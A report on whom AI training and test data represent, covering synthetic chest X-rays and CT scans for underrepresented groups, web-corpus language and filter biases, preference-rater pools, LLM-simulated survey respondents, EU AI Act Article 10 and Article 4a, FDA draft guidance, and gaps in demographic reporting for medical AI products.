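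Overall, 9.4% of requests failed. About 58,000 failed in the Asian category, or 37% of the requests in that category, compared with fewer than 300 in each of the White, Black and Hispanic categories. The 97,903 Asian images that passed are 40 times as many as the 2,452 real ones, but they are variations on what the generator learned from those real images. The filter may narrow the range further, since it keeps the images whose race a classifier recognises most easily.

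Moroianu and colleagues tested the diagnostic models on X-rays from five institutions. Mixing real and synthetic images raised AUC by an average of 2.7%. Training on synthetic images first and then fine-tuning on real ones raised it by 6.5%, and cut the gap between groups in missed diagnoses by 19.3%. On the Boston data, however, the AUC gap between the best and worst combinations of sex and race stayed at 0.149. Asian women, whose images had been multiplied the most, benefited least there, with no significant gain. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the overall gain came from balancing the data and how much from extra training on 565,000 X-ray-like images.

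*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on that question from models that diagnose Covid-19 from CT scans. Models pretrained on a demographically balanced synthetic set did better than models pretrained on a synthetic set with the real data's demographic mix. The order of training also mattered a great deal. The table shows the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers, for the combination of sex and age with the lowest score.

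| Training data | Score for the worst group |
|---|---|
| 58,499 real images | 0.17 |
| 500 real and 40,000 synthetic images, mixed | 0.16 |
| 40,000 synthetic images, then 585 real ones | 0.52 |

When synthetic and real images are mixed, the synthetic ones outnumber the real ones 80 to 1, so the generator's flaws can outweigh what the model learns from real images. Training on the real images last corrects some of those flaws. But the best result relied on far more than 585 real images, because the generator was trained on 62,829. The tests appear to use that same set, which may inflate the gain.

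Another approach builds rare combinations out of common ones. In the Boston data, the rarest combinations of age, sex and race have only 47 to 92 images each, from as few as 26 patients. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to represent age, sex and race separately, then used it to generate X-rays for 16 combinations that they had removed from its training data. Two radiologists rated the realism of these images at 4.17 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.36 for RoentGen-v2's method and 4.92 for real X-rays. Diagnostic models trained only on CompDiff's images scored about 0.01 higher in AUC than models trained on RoentGen-v2's.

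This method assumes that a generator can learn what an X-ray of an Asian woman over 80 looks like from X-rays of other Asian people, other women and other old people. If a disease looks different only in Asian women over 80, the generator can't learn that difference from the other X-rays, so its images may look realistic but be wrong.

Other teams also report gains. *FairGen* (2026), for example, added physicians' preferences to the generator's training and improved accuracy for dark skin and for people over 75 without lowering it for majority groups. But Ktena and colleagues warn that a generator may reproduce only part of the real variation within a group, or produce incorrect images that lead a diagnostic model to make wrong predictions with high confidence. They recommend using synthetic data as a complement to collecting real data.

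Synthetic images can also replace missing test cases. In the study of rare combinations, Ibrahim and colleagues used them to estimate one model's AUC for each combination of age, sex and race. For the nine rarest combinations, the average error was 0.023, compared with 0.074 for a small real test set with 6 to 47 images per combination. For the nine most common, the real test set had the smaller average error, 0.010 compared with 0.038 for the synthetic images. The researchers could measure these errors only because they had a larger set of real images to compare with, and they still recommend real data for the final check.

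### What stays missing

Suppose 1% of patients in group B have an unusual form of a disease. A random sample of 100 people from B will contain no such patient 37% of the time. Weighting that sample by 10 doesn't add the missing cases, and a generator trained on it has no example of them to learn from. If the sample contains one such patient, weighting counts that patient as 10, which also amplifies anything else unusual about their scan.

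Reweighting and synthetic data also cannot make up for people who are missing from the data for reasons connected with the label. If the sickest patients in group B never reach the hospital, the reweighted and synthetic data will also make the group look too healthy. Neither method corrects wrong labels. Reweighting gives group B's missed diagnoses more influence, and a generator trained on them will produce sick patients labelled "healthy".

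Filling these gaps requires new observations, which can come from recruiting people outside the original sampling frame or giving a definitive test to a random sample of the group. Even a few new observations can be more useful for testing than for training. If a developer has 100 real cases from B and uses them all to set weights or train a generator, none are left to test whether the method worked.

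## Whom do the data behind language models represent?

Developers train a chatbot on two kinds of data. The first is text, mostly from the web, on which the model learns to predict the next word in a stage called pretraining. The second is human judgements. People compare several answers to the same request, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely.

Whether either body of data is representative depends on the target population, which could be, for example, the model's users, speakers of the languages it answers in, or citizens of the countries where it operates. A panel matched to the US census represents American adults, including those who never use a chatbot, but excludes all users in India.

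### The languages and regions of web text

Many open text collections start from the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages. Common Crawl tries to make every monthly crawl a representative and diverse sample of the web, so its population is pages rather than people. On its blog, Common Crawl acknowledges that the data have always been biased towards English.

English's share of the web depends on whether one counts documents or sites. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) processed 96 crawls from 2013 to 2024 for *FineWeb2*, and about 40% of the documents passed their test for English. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* counts sites, and put English at 49.6% in February 2026, with Spanish and German at 6.0% each. Its figure for German fell from 6.0% in 2019 to 2.0% in 2022 and then recovered, which looks more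 like a change in measurement than in the web.

For regions, Common Crawl publishes the share of pages by domain ending, such as .de for Germany.

| Domain ending | 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com and .net | 68.2% | 45.0% |
| Europe | 12.8% | 29.7% |
| Asia | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| South America | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| North America | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Oceania | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Africa | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The North American figure is far too low because most American sites use .com and .net, which don't indicate a location. The African figure is probably too low as well, but Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, and a few African sites using .com would not account for a gap that large.

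Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026), in *FineWeb-CLaR*, searched the web addresses of 30.9 billion documents for signs of their region, but could assign one to only 25.6% of them. The largest combination of language and region was British English, with 1.33 billion documents, while Chichewa in Malawi had 546. Among the 5,954 combinations with enough text to study, 34% drew more than half their documents from a single web domain, so a language can look well supplied when most of its text comes from one site. The region labels are rough. Even in the most reliable tier, they matched the page's declared locale only 41% of the time.

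Counting by language alone also hides differences within a language. Al Ghussin and colleagues compared the mix of topics in Arabic text from Egypt and Morocco, and found that the distance between them was about 40 times that normally found between random halves of one region's text. The size of that difference is uncertain because their automatic topic labels matched human annotators' labels only 22% of the time.

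An earlier version of the analysis nearly led to a false report that the corpus had almost nothing on some cultural topics from the whole Caribbean. That version used only about a fiftieth of the English text, and much of the Caribbean's web is in English. The gap disappeared when the full corpus was analysed.

### What the filters remove

Developers throw away most of a crawl. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) audits C4, an English corpus that Google researchers made from the April 2019 crawl and used to train the T5 model. Filtering cut 1.1 billion documents to 365 million.

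About 51% of a sample of the remaining pages were hosted in the United States. For every 10,000 pages hosted there, about 340 were hosted in India, 10 in the Philippines, 6 in Pakistan and 3 in Nigeria, although each of those countries has tens of millions of English speakers. Many sites rent servers abroad, so a server's location doesn't reliably show where the author is, but such mismatches would have to be very common to explain these ratios.

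One filter removed every document containing any word from a list of "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues estimated each document's dialect with a model trained on tweets and found that the filter removed 42% of documents in African American English, 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Only about 31% of the removed documents they sampled fell into largely sexual clusters. Others were about medicine, science or law. In a hand-checked sample of removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

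The word list explains less of the final imbalance than those removal rates suggest. African American English made up 0.07% of the finished corpus, and the 42% removal rate implies that it made up only about 0.11% before the filter ran. Most of the shortage therefore either arose earlier, through what people publish, what the crawler collects and what the other filters discard, or reflects a dialect model that may not recognise the dialect in more formal writing.

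*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studies web authors directly, using the "about" pages on which many website owners describe themselves. The researchers collected 10.3 million of these pages, extracted each owner's topics, occupation and country, and paired each page with another from the same site. They then applied ten filters, one at a time. Some test whether a page is in English, and others score its "quality", often by how closely it resembles a reference collection such as Wikipedia.

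The reference collection largely determined whose pages were kept. Keeping only the 10% of pages scored highest by a classifier trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to would retain 43% of those by game developers. Removing only the lowest-scoring 10% would remove 31% of those by home inspectors. Pages associated with less prestigious occupations scored lower on the quality models, though the relationship was weak. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, individuals' pages did better than organisations', partly because many organisations' pages are short product listings.

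Geography mattered most for the English tests. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Subject matter explained part of this difference, but pages from Asia still scored lowest after the researchers allowed for topic and length. The tests wrongly classed product names and place names as foreign words, and they gave lower scores to pages with the same text in two languages. Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's scores and its wealth.

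Neither audit compared models trained with and without the removed pages, so neither shows how much the removals change a model's behaviour. Dodge and colleagues came closest, finding that a question-answering model built on T5 tended to link "Jewish" with favourable statements and "Arab" with unfavourable ones when it had to choose between the two ethnicities. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". They claim only a correlation between the model's answers and the text.

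### Corpora for more languages

The language identifier determines which languages a multilingual corpus can contain, because text in a language it has no label for is lost or mislabelled as another language. Penedo and colleagues chose GlotLID, which recognises 1,880 languages, instead of a tool that recognises 176.

Such tools also give each document a confidence score, and earlier corpora applied one cut-off to every language. mC4, for example, kept only documents scoring above 70%. Penedo and colleagues trained models at a range of cut-offs and found that the best cut-off was above 80% for Arabic and Russian but around 30% for Swahili, where even that discarded almost 65% of documents. They therefore set each language's cut-off one standard deviation below its median confidence score, within limits of 30% and 90%. They also adapted the quality rules using each language's own statistics,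 because a rule about average word length that suits German would discard good Chinese text.

To test each step, they trained pairs of small models in each of nine languages, differing only in whether the training data had been through that step. They then compared the finished corpus with earlier multilingual corpora in 14 languages, five of which had not been used to design it. The new corpus produced better models in 11 of the 14. In some languages, a corpus designed by specialists in that language was better still.

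These benchmarks test general ability, and Penedo and colleagues say that they do not measure bias or diversity. Because each model was trained on one language, the benchmarks also cannot show how languages compete inside one model. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 have at least 10,000 documents, and in 70% of them more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model could learn a language's grammar from scripture but little about how its speakers argue or joke.

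Language labels are often wrong. For *CommonLID* (2026), Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues asked speakers of 109 language varieties to mark web text in their own language, then tested eight language identification tools on it. GlotLID's average score for the languages it covers was 96.5 out of 100 on clean, professionally translated sentences and 68.6 on the web text, though the two tests cover different languages, so the scores are not strictly comparable. The tools may do even worse on web text in general, because the researchers used existing tools to find pages for people to mark, and speakers never saw text that no tool recognised. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4 and estimated that only 42.2% of its documents were genuine, high-quality Yiddish.

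Quality classifiers cover fewer languages than language identification tools do. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) lists recent classifiers that cover 20 and 17 languages. It notes that developers either needed good text in each language to train their classifiers or have not tested them beyond well-resourced languages.

Developers then have to decide how much text to use from each language, and scarcity limits the choice. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026), which presents a corpus and model for South Africa's eleven official written languages, tried a more balanced mix that capped the larger languages, but returned to the natural proportions to keep as much good text as possible. It did cap each language's share of the validation data, so that the largest languages would not dominate the choice of which version of the model to keep.

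### Who judges the answers

Far fewer people supply the judgements than the text, and developers often disclose little about these raters. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, describe earlier samples as small or biased, with many raters from narrow crowdwork or technology communities, and set out to recruit more widely. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, later introduced Meta's larger Community Alignment dataset and compared it with PRISM and a collection that Anthropic released in 2022.

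| | Anthropic, 2022 | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters in subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | 473, in the US and UK | 2,215, in five countries |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

In the Anthropic collection each rater made nearly 1,500 comparisons on average, so one person's taste could carry real weight.

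For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They matched samples of 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States to census figures, and ran separate studies in 33 other countries with quotas to keep any one region from dominating. Each participant described their background and values, then held up to six conversations, two on any subject, two about their values and two on something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant scored each answer on a sliding scale. The sample is still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. About 84% had already used a language model, so the sample may represent language model users better than it represents citizens.

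Community Alignment covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Its raters came through a data-labelling company and earned $28 to $90 an hour. Zhang and colleagues call their matched subset "balanced" rather than representative because they did not match it on education or region. Several people often rated the same prompt, which lets researchers separate disagreement about an answer from differences in what people ask. *PRISM-X* (2026) extends PRISM with experiments on fine-tuning models to individual people.

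### What changes when the raters change

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to simulate different panels choosing a model. They drew a panel at random, found the model it rated highest, and measured how much other people liked that model. Panels of 10 or 20 picked worse models for the American sample than panels of 100 did, and all-male panels did worse than mixed ones. All-white panels did slightly better than representative ones for the population as a whole, but worse for people who were not white.

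Rankings also varied by participants' location. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Rankings from samples of only 100 people were very noisy, though, so some of these shifts may be due to chance.

That experiment changes which finished model wins. Zhang and colleagues asked whether different raters would produce a different model, and found that this depends on which answers the raters can choose from. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four candidate answers are secular, a rater who would prefer a religious reply has to pick one of them, and the dataset records a preference for secular replies.

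One study sampled sets of four answers to 60 everyday requests from each of 21 models. For requests where the contrast between traditional and secular values was relevant, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer expressing traditional values. Asking a model instead to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%.

They then fine-tuned two Llama models on PRISM's prompts, using a judge model to choose whichever answer better fitted one given value. The judge simulated an extreme rater pool in which everybody holds that value. With ordinary candidate answers, the trained models beat the originals on that value only slightly more often than chance, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With the deliberately varied answers, they won about 70–90% of comparisons. The same judge chose the training answers and scored the results, which may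 inflate the percentages, but this was true under both conditions. The candidate answers act like a sampling frame for opinions, and a broader panel of raters cannot make up for views missing from that frame.

The same paper measured how far models' answers were from public preferences. YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the five countries, with samples matched to each nation on age, gender, education and region. Participants chose between answers the researchers had written to express opposing values, and the 21 models answered the same requests freely. People's choices varied widely in every country. The models' English answers clustered almost entirely at the secular and individualist end, in an area that contained only 41% of people's scores.

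That figure probably overstates the mismatch. Participants could also choose a fourth option, an ordinary answer from a Llama model, but the main analysis excludes those choices. People who were happy with a typical chatbot answer therefore counted for less. The models' answers also varied with language, and some moved towards traditional values in Hindi.

### Models as survey respondents

Some researchers and companies survey a language model instead of the public. They give it a profile, such as "a 45-year-old woman from Ohio with a college degree", ask it a question, and repeat this with thousands of profiles that match the census.

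Average survey answers simulated by language models can be close to real ones. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a demanding test, in which the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and compared the simulated answers with a real 2026 survey. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in a question's average was 0.06, and 14 of 22 questions were within 0.10. The simulation also predicted which questions would divide people, and in which direction, for three of the four group divisions tested. It failed on political ideology, where a pilot on the 2024 survey had predicted the right direction for only 12 of 32 questions, fewer than expected by chance.

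The simulated people also agreed with one another more than real people did. This can happen even when the average is right. Suppose 40% of group X and 60% of an equally large group Y support a policy. If a model always gives each group's more common answer, the simulated survey will show no support in X and 100% support in Y. Overall support is still 50%, but the disagreement within each group has disappeared, and the gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to 100.

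Real simulations make milder versions of both mistakes. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested four models on the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. In all four models' answers, identity predicted attitudes far better than it does among real people, for nearly every combination of question and group. In a task about choosing which segment of the public to target, the models inflated the gaps between segments, which a company would use to make that choice, two to four times.

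Fine-tuning a model on real survey data helps somewhat. In the 2026 test, a model trained on an earlier wave of the survey correctly ranked the questions by how much people disagreed, but it still underestimated the amount of disagreement. Richer profiles may help more. Park, Zou and colleagues (2026), cited in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), report that simulations grounded in people's detailed self-reports are more accurate and less distorted.

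*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) adds a baseline that uses only the frequencies of other respondents' answers and no information about the person being simulated. A simulation that predicts no better than this baseline provides no useful information about individuals. The paper also cites evidence that the order and labelling of the answer options strongly affect models' answers. Correcting an average with about 100 human responses, as in the earlier example of labelling comments, does not restore the missing disagreement or remove the exaggerated group differences.

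At present, simulated respondents seem good enough for testing draft questions before a real survey, but they are a poor substitute for asking members of a minority or political faction what they think.

### Should a model mirror the public?

A survey simulation is wrong if it doesn't reproduce the public's opinions, but it is much less clear that a chatbot should reproduce them. If 60% of a country supports a policy, a chatbot could always argue for it, set out both sides, or decline to discuss it.

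There may be no majority to follow, even if the aim is to please the most people. In PRISM's American sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice when it appeared beside three others picked at random. Kirk and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one model to satisfy everyone.

Zhang and colleagues want models to be able to learn the full range of preferences. They argue that every proposed remedy needs this, whether developers adapt a model to each user, combine preferences by some kind of vote, or reproduce the spread of opinion. In their experiments, they trained models to promote one set of values, but only to test the data. They do not propose releasing such a model.

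Kirk and colleagues doubt that preferences are always the right guide. People may want something despite evidence that it harms them, such as a chatbot that behaves like a person. They may also want something that conflicts with other people's interests. Some questions also have a correct answer, whatever the public thinks. The participants made a similar distinction when they rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89, while sharing the participant's values averaged 54, with opinions spread widely on both sides.

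Raters dislike it when a model declines to answer. In PRISM, refusals lowered a model's score, and phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered it by a smaller amount. Training on these ratings will therefore push a model towards giving opinions, even if its developers would rather it stayed neutral.

Separating what a model learns from what it says resolves part of the dispute. There is a strong case for training data that covers many views, because a model can't explain a view it hasn't learned or recognize when a user holds it. But this doesn't mean the model should endorse every view it has learned, or the most common one. Kirk and colleagues recommend that developers at least disclose how raters disagreed before combining their answers, so that others can see whose preferences were overruled.

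## What must developers check and disclose, and do they?

A European Union law requires developers of some AI systems to use representative data and check it for bias, but the EU has postponed this requirement until December 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has published detailed advice that manufacturers don't have to follow. Outsiders therefore depend largely on what developers choose to publish to learn about the people represented in a product's data.

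### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. A system can count as high-risk if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring. An AI component can also count as high-risk if it is part of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device.

The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the Act's rule on data as amended in July 2026. Data for training, validation and testing must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. They must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". A summary on the same page leaves out both qualifications, but only the article itself is binding. Providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, must also:

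- examine the data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination;
- take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases;
- identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and work out how to fill them;
- state their assumptions about what the data measure.

The last duty would apply to a label such as medical spending, which the American health program used as a stand-in for medical need.

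The article requires data with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The data must also take account of the place and setting. Brazilian data alone could therefore be insufficient for a hate speech filter sold in Portugal, if the filter's use counted as high-risk. Several datasets can meet the standard together even if none does alone. The article sets no minimum number of examples and doesn't choose between reflection and coverage.

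None of this is enforceable yet. The duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The stated reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

Systems already on the market by then are largely exempt. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it without meeting Article 10 unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

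Article 10 doesn't apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, unless a developer builds one into a high-risk system. Providers of these models have separate duties, including publishing a summary of the content they used for training.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Developers can't compare error rates between ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to which group. European privacy law treats ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation as "special categories" of data, which organisations generally may not use without a specific legal ground. The AI Act originally gave only providers of high-risk systems a ground for using such data to check for bias. The 2026 amendment moved this rule to a new Article 4a and extended it to the providers and users of all AI systems and models. Article 4a already applies, unlike the duties in Article 10.

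The permission covers only what is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The Commission had proposed a looser test of necessity. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities asked in January 2026 for the strict one to stay, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that lawmakers restored it. Developers must also meet six conditions:

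1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents it.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The developer deletes the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
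6. The developer's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

Developers can often meet the first condition for a small group, because a generator trained on few examples of the group can't show how a model treats its other members. The fourth and fifth conditions may make good checking harder. An outside auditor may not be able to work directly with the records, and a developer who retrains the model a year later may have to collect the same information again.

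Article 4a allows but does not require a search for bias in systems that aren't high-risk. To show why this wider permission is needed, the European Union gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits and licences, where bias could shut some groups out of public services.

### Technical standards

Standards are meant to turn a phrase like "sufficiently representative" into something a company can test. Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised European standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A company may also prove compliance in another way. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is responsible for writing these standards. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), a set of slides by the convenor of one of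 the committee's working groups, starts from the wording of Article 10.

International standards include the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for machine learning and the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027 on bias in AI systems. They are voluntary unless a contract or law makes them compulsory. A general standard is unlikely to settle how many examples each group needs, since that depends on the task.

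### What the FDA recommends

The FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. Every page is marked "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations" and "Draft – Not for Implementation". The draft recommends that a device's labelling describe the data used to develop the model, including their sources, the study sites, the number of examples and the demographic distributions. It also recommends that the labelling explain how well the device performs across important subgroups, defined by patient characteristics such as sex, age, race and disease severity, and by site and equipment.

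Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient* summarises the advice on testing. Manufacturers should test on data from sites that did not supply the training data, plan subgroup comparisons in advance, and leave the test data uncleaned. Cleaning can remove some groups more than others.

Some binding rules support this advice. US law requires labelling with adequate directions for use, and the FDA suggests that clearly describing the model and its training data could be one way to meet that requirement. Most authorised devices must also have a public summary, according to MedTech Dive, a trade news site. But no rule described in the draft requires a set share or number of patients from any group.

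Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that AI is among the FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. A final version of the 2025 draft would still be a recommendation.

Buyers can make advice binding by writing it into a contract. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) urges hospital leaders to demand transparency from their suppliers as federal requirements narrow, and provides sample contract clauses and a checklist to use before buying. Small clinics have less power than large hospital groups to insist on such terms, and Runquist proposes a tiered approach for smaller institutions.

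### Forms for describing a dataset

*Datasheets for Datasets*, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues first circulated in 2018, lists questions for dataset creators about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and who should use it. Several questions concern who the dataset might leave out. They cover whether it is a sample of a larger set, and if so which one, whether it is representative of that set and how the creators checked, and why not if it isn't. They also cover whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, such as age groups, and how these are distributed. Other questions cover whether people consented, whether they can withdraw consent, and how much the collectors were paid.

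For the chest X-rays from three university hospitals described earlier, a useful answer would identify the larger set as all adults in the country who have a chest X-ray. It would also explain that patients of rural clinics are missing because the developers had access only to the hospitals' archives, and give the number of patients whose race nobody recorded. The form's usefulness depends on the candour of whoever completes it, because they could also fill the same box with "the data are diverse", which tells the reader almost nothing.

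The STANDING Together recommendations, which Alderman, Palmer and colleagues published in 2025, are specific to health data. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to the 29 recommendations. Under the first part, those who compile a dataset should report which groups it contains, how they recorded people's attributes, why information is missing, and what limitations could affect particular groups. Under the second, those who use the dataset to build or test a model should identify the groups at risk of harm in the setting where the model will be used, then check how it performs for those groups.

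This division of labour is sensible, because the people who compile a dataset can't foresee every use. A dataset with few children may be fine for a model that detects prostate cancer but useless for one that detects broken wrists. Alderman and colleagues also say that no dataset is free of limitations, and that readers should treat a failure to report any as a limitation in itself.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | What it covers about missing people |
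|---|---|---|
| Article 10 of the AI Act | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Gaps that prevent compliance, and how to fill them |
| FDA draft guidance | Advice | Demographics of the development data, and performance by subgroup |
| Datasheets for Datasets | Voluntary, unless a publisher or employer requires it | The larger set, whether the sample represents it, and why not |
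| STANDING Together | Voluntary | Groups in the data, reasons for missing information, and likely effects |

Article 10 requires providers to find gaps in their data, but it doesn't itself require them to publish what they find. Datasheets are usually public, although they don't make anyone look for gaps.

### What developers report

*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products on patients. Of the 545 studies, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age or race. Only 77 (14%) gave both the numbers and the product's performance for each group. Those 77 studies covered 52 products, so the other 200 had no such study.

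Researchers described sex more often than any other attribute. Among studies that did not cover organs such as the breast and prostate, 81% gave the number of men and women, but only 16% of those compared results for the two. Eight of the 545 studies gave both patient numbers and results by race or ethnicity.

An overall score can hide poor detection in one group of patients. Walston and colleagues give the example of a product that detects 84% of cases in a group of patients who are 47% women. Suppose there are 100 ill patients, 47 of them women, and the product misses 16. If all 16 are women, it has detected only 31 of the 47, or 66%. If 14 of the 100 ill patients belong to a smaller group, the product could miss all of them and still score 84%. These are the worst possible results, and nobody has shown that any product is this unequal. The calculation also depends on each group's share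 of the ill patients, which may differ from its share of all patients.

Even when researchers record patients' groups, they may have too few patients to compare them. Walston and colleagues examined 21 datasets used to test software that detects tuberculosis, and judged that 14 of them (67%) may be too small for a comparison by sex. They calculated that a comparison needs about 139 patients of each sex with the disease. If a tenth of patients have it, that means about 2,800 patients, split evenly by sex. One dataset had 5,887 people but only about 18 with tuberculosis. The threshold is lenient, since 139 cases per sex would estimate each sex's detection rate to within about 5 percentage points, but the difference between the two rates only to within about 7.

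Reviews of other documents also find large gaps. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers the public summaries of 691 devices cleared by July 2023. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers the summaries of the 168 devices authorised in 2024. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* (Ong, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) covers 268 papers on eye care published between June 2020 and June 2023.

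| Review | Documents | Described patients by race or ethnicity | Gave results by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 FDA summaries, 1995–2023 | At most 4.5% | 8.7% |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168 FDA summaries, 2024 | 15.5% | Not counted |
| Walston and colleagues | 545 studies of radiology products | 8% | 15% |
| Ong and colleagues | 268 papers on eye care | 36%, including ancestry | Not counted |

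The 4.5% in the first row is the share of summaries that reported any demographic characteristics. The 15% for radiology includes six studies that reported results by group but not the number of patients in each group.

The FDA summaries seem to be improving. Almarie and colleagues compare their 15.5% with 3.6% in an earlier review of devices authorised up to 2023. Of the 2024 summaries, 43.5% reported patients' sex. Lin and colleagues found that 19.3% of devices cleared from 2021 onwards had results by group, compared with 2.5% of those cleared earlier.

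Journal articles show no such rise. Walston and colleagues found no significant increase over the years in the share of studies that reported results by group. In the eye-care papers, the share that reported race, ethnicity or ancestry was 46% in 2020, based on only 28 papers, and then 24%, 44% and 35% in the next three years.

### What a missing figure means

These rates measure what an outsider can check. A device's data may have included every racial group even if its summary doesn't mention race. The manufacturer may have tested the device on a diverse set of patients but left the breakdown out of a short public document, or sent it to the FDA in confidence. It may also have published the figures elsewhere, since Lin and colleagues found peer-reviewed research on 39% of the devices.

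Disclosure doesn't prove that the data were adequate. Only 31 of the 691 summaries gave demographic characteristics, and in 13 of those, fewer than 20% of participants came from racial or ethnic minorities. Whether that share fairly reflects the patients may depend on the country.

These reviews also focus on the patients a product was tested on. A company can publish a full breakdown of its test patients without disclosing the make-up of its training data, which also remained unknown for the commercial face and speech systems. Good test results for each group are more useful to a hospital choosing a product than a description of the training data, but the training data matter more to a researcher trying to explain an unequal result.

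Walston and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which regulators have too little data on bias to write rules, and the data stay incomplete because no rules require them. They also point out that approval by the FDA or its European equivalent means that a product works for its intended use, not that anyone has found it safe and unbiased for each group.

### Privacy, categories and cost

Patients may decline to give their ethnicity, and Walston and colleagues consider it impractical to demand that hospitals collect more of this data. They suggest that researchers who lack it label unknown values clearly and run a second test on a benchmark dataset that includes it. The second test can show that a model does worse for one group, though the benchmark's patients may differ from the local ones.

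Privacy law is a weak explanation for much of the missing demographic information. Sex and age aren't special categories in European law, yet more than half of the 2024 FDA summaries left out patients' sex. Publishing totals is also much less intrusive than sharing records. A count of 4,200 women identifies nobody, though a count of one Samoan woman over 80 at a named clinic might identify her. Developers can report such small counts as "fewer than 10", so readers still learn that the group is scarce.

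**Disputed categories.** Race is a social category whose meaning varies between countries, so Ong and colleagues analysed American studies separately. Even there, of the 41 papers that reported race and had funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), only 10 used the NIH's recommended terms and only seven explained how they had determined race. Papers could also fail the test on wording alone, for example by reporting patients' sex as "women" and "men" instead of "female" and "male", although readers would learn just as much from either.

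How the researchers assigned the category matters more. A patient's own answer, a receptionist's guess and a model's inference from a photograph can all be recorded under "race", but they contain different errors. Developers can keep the original answers, say who gave them, and add an attribute closer to the suspected cause of bias, such as skin tone for a camera or dialect for a speech recogniser. Even when people disagree over which categories to use, developers should report some and explain their choice.

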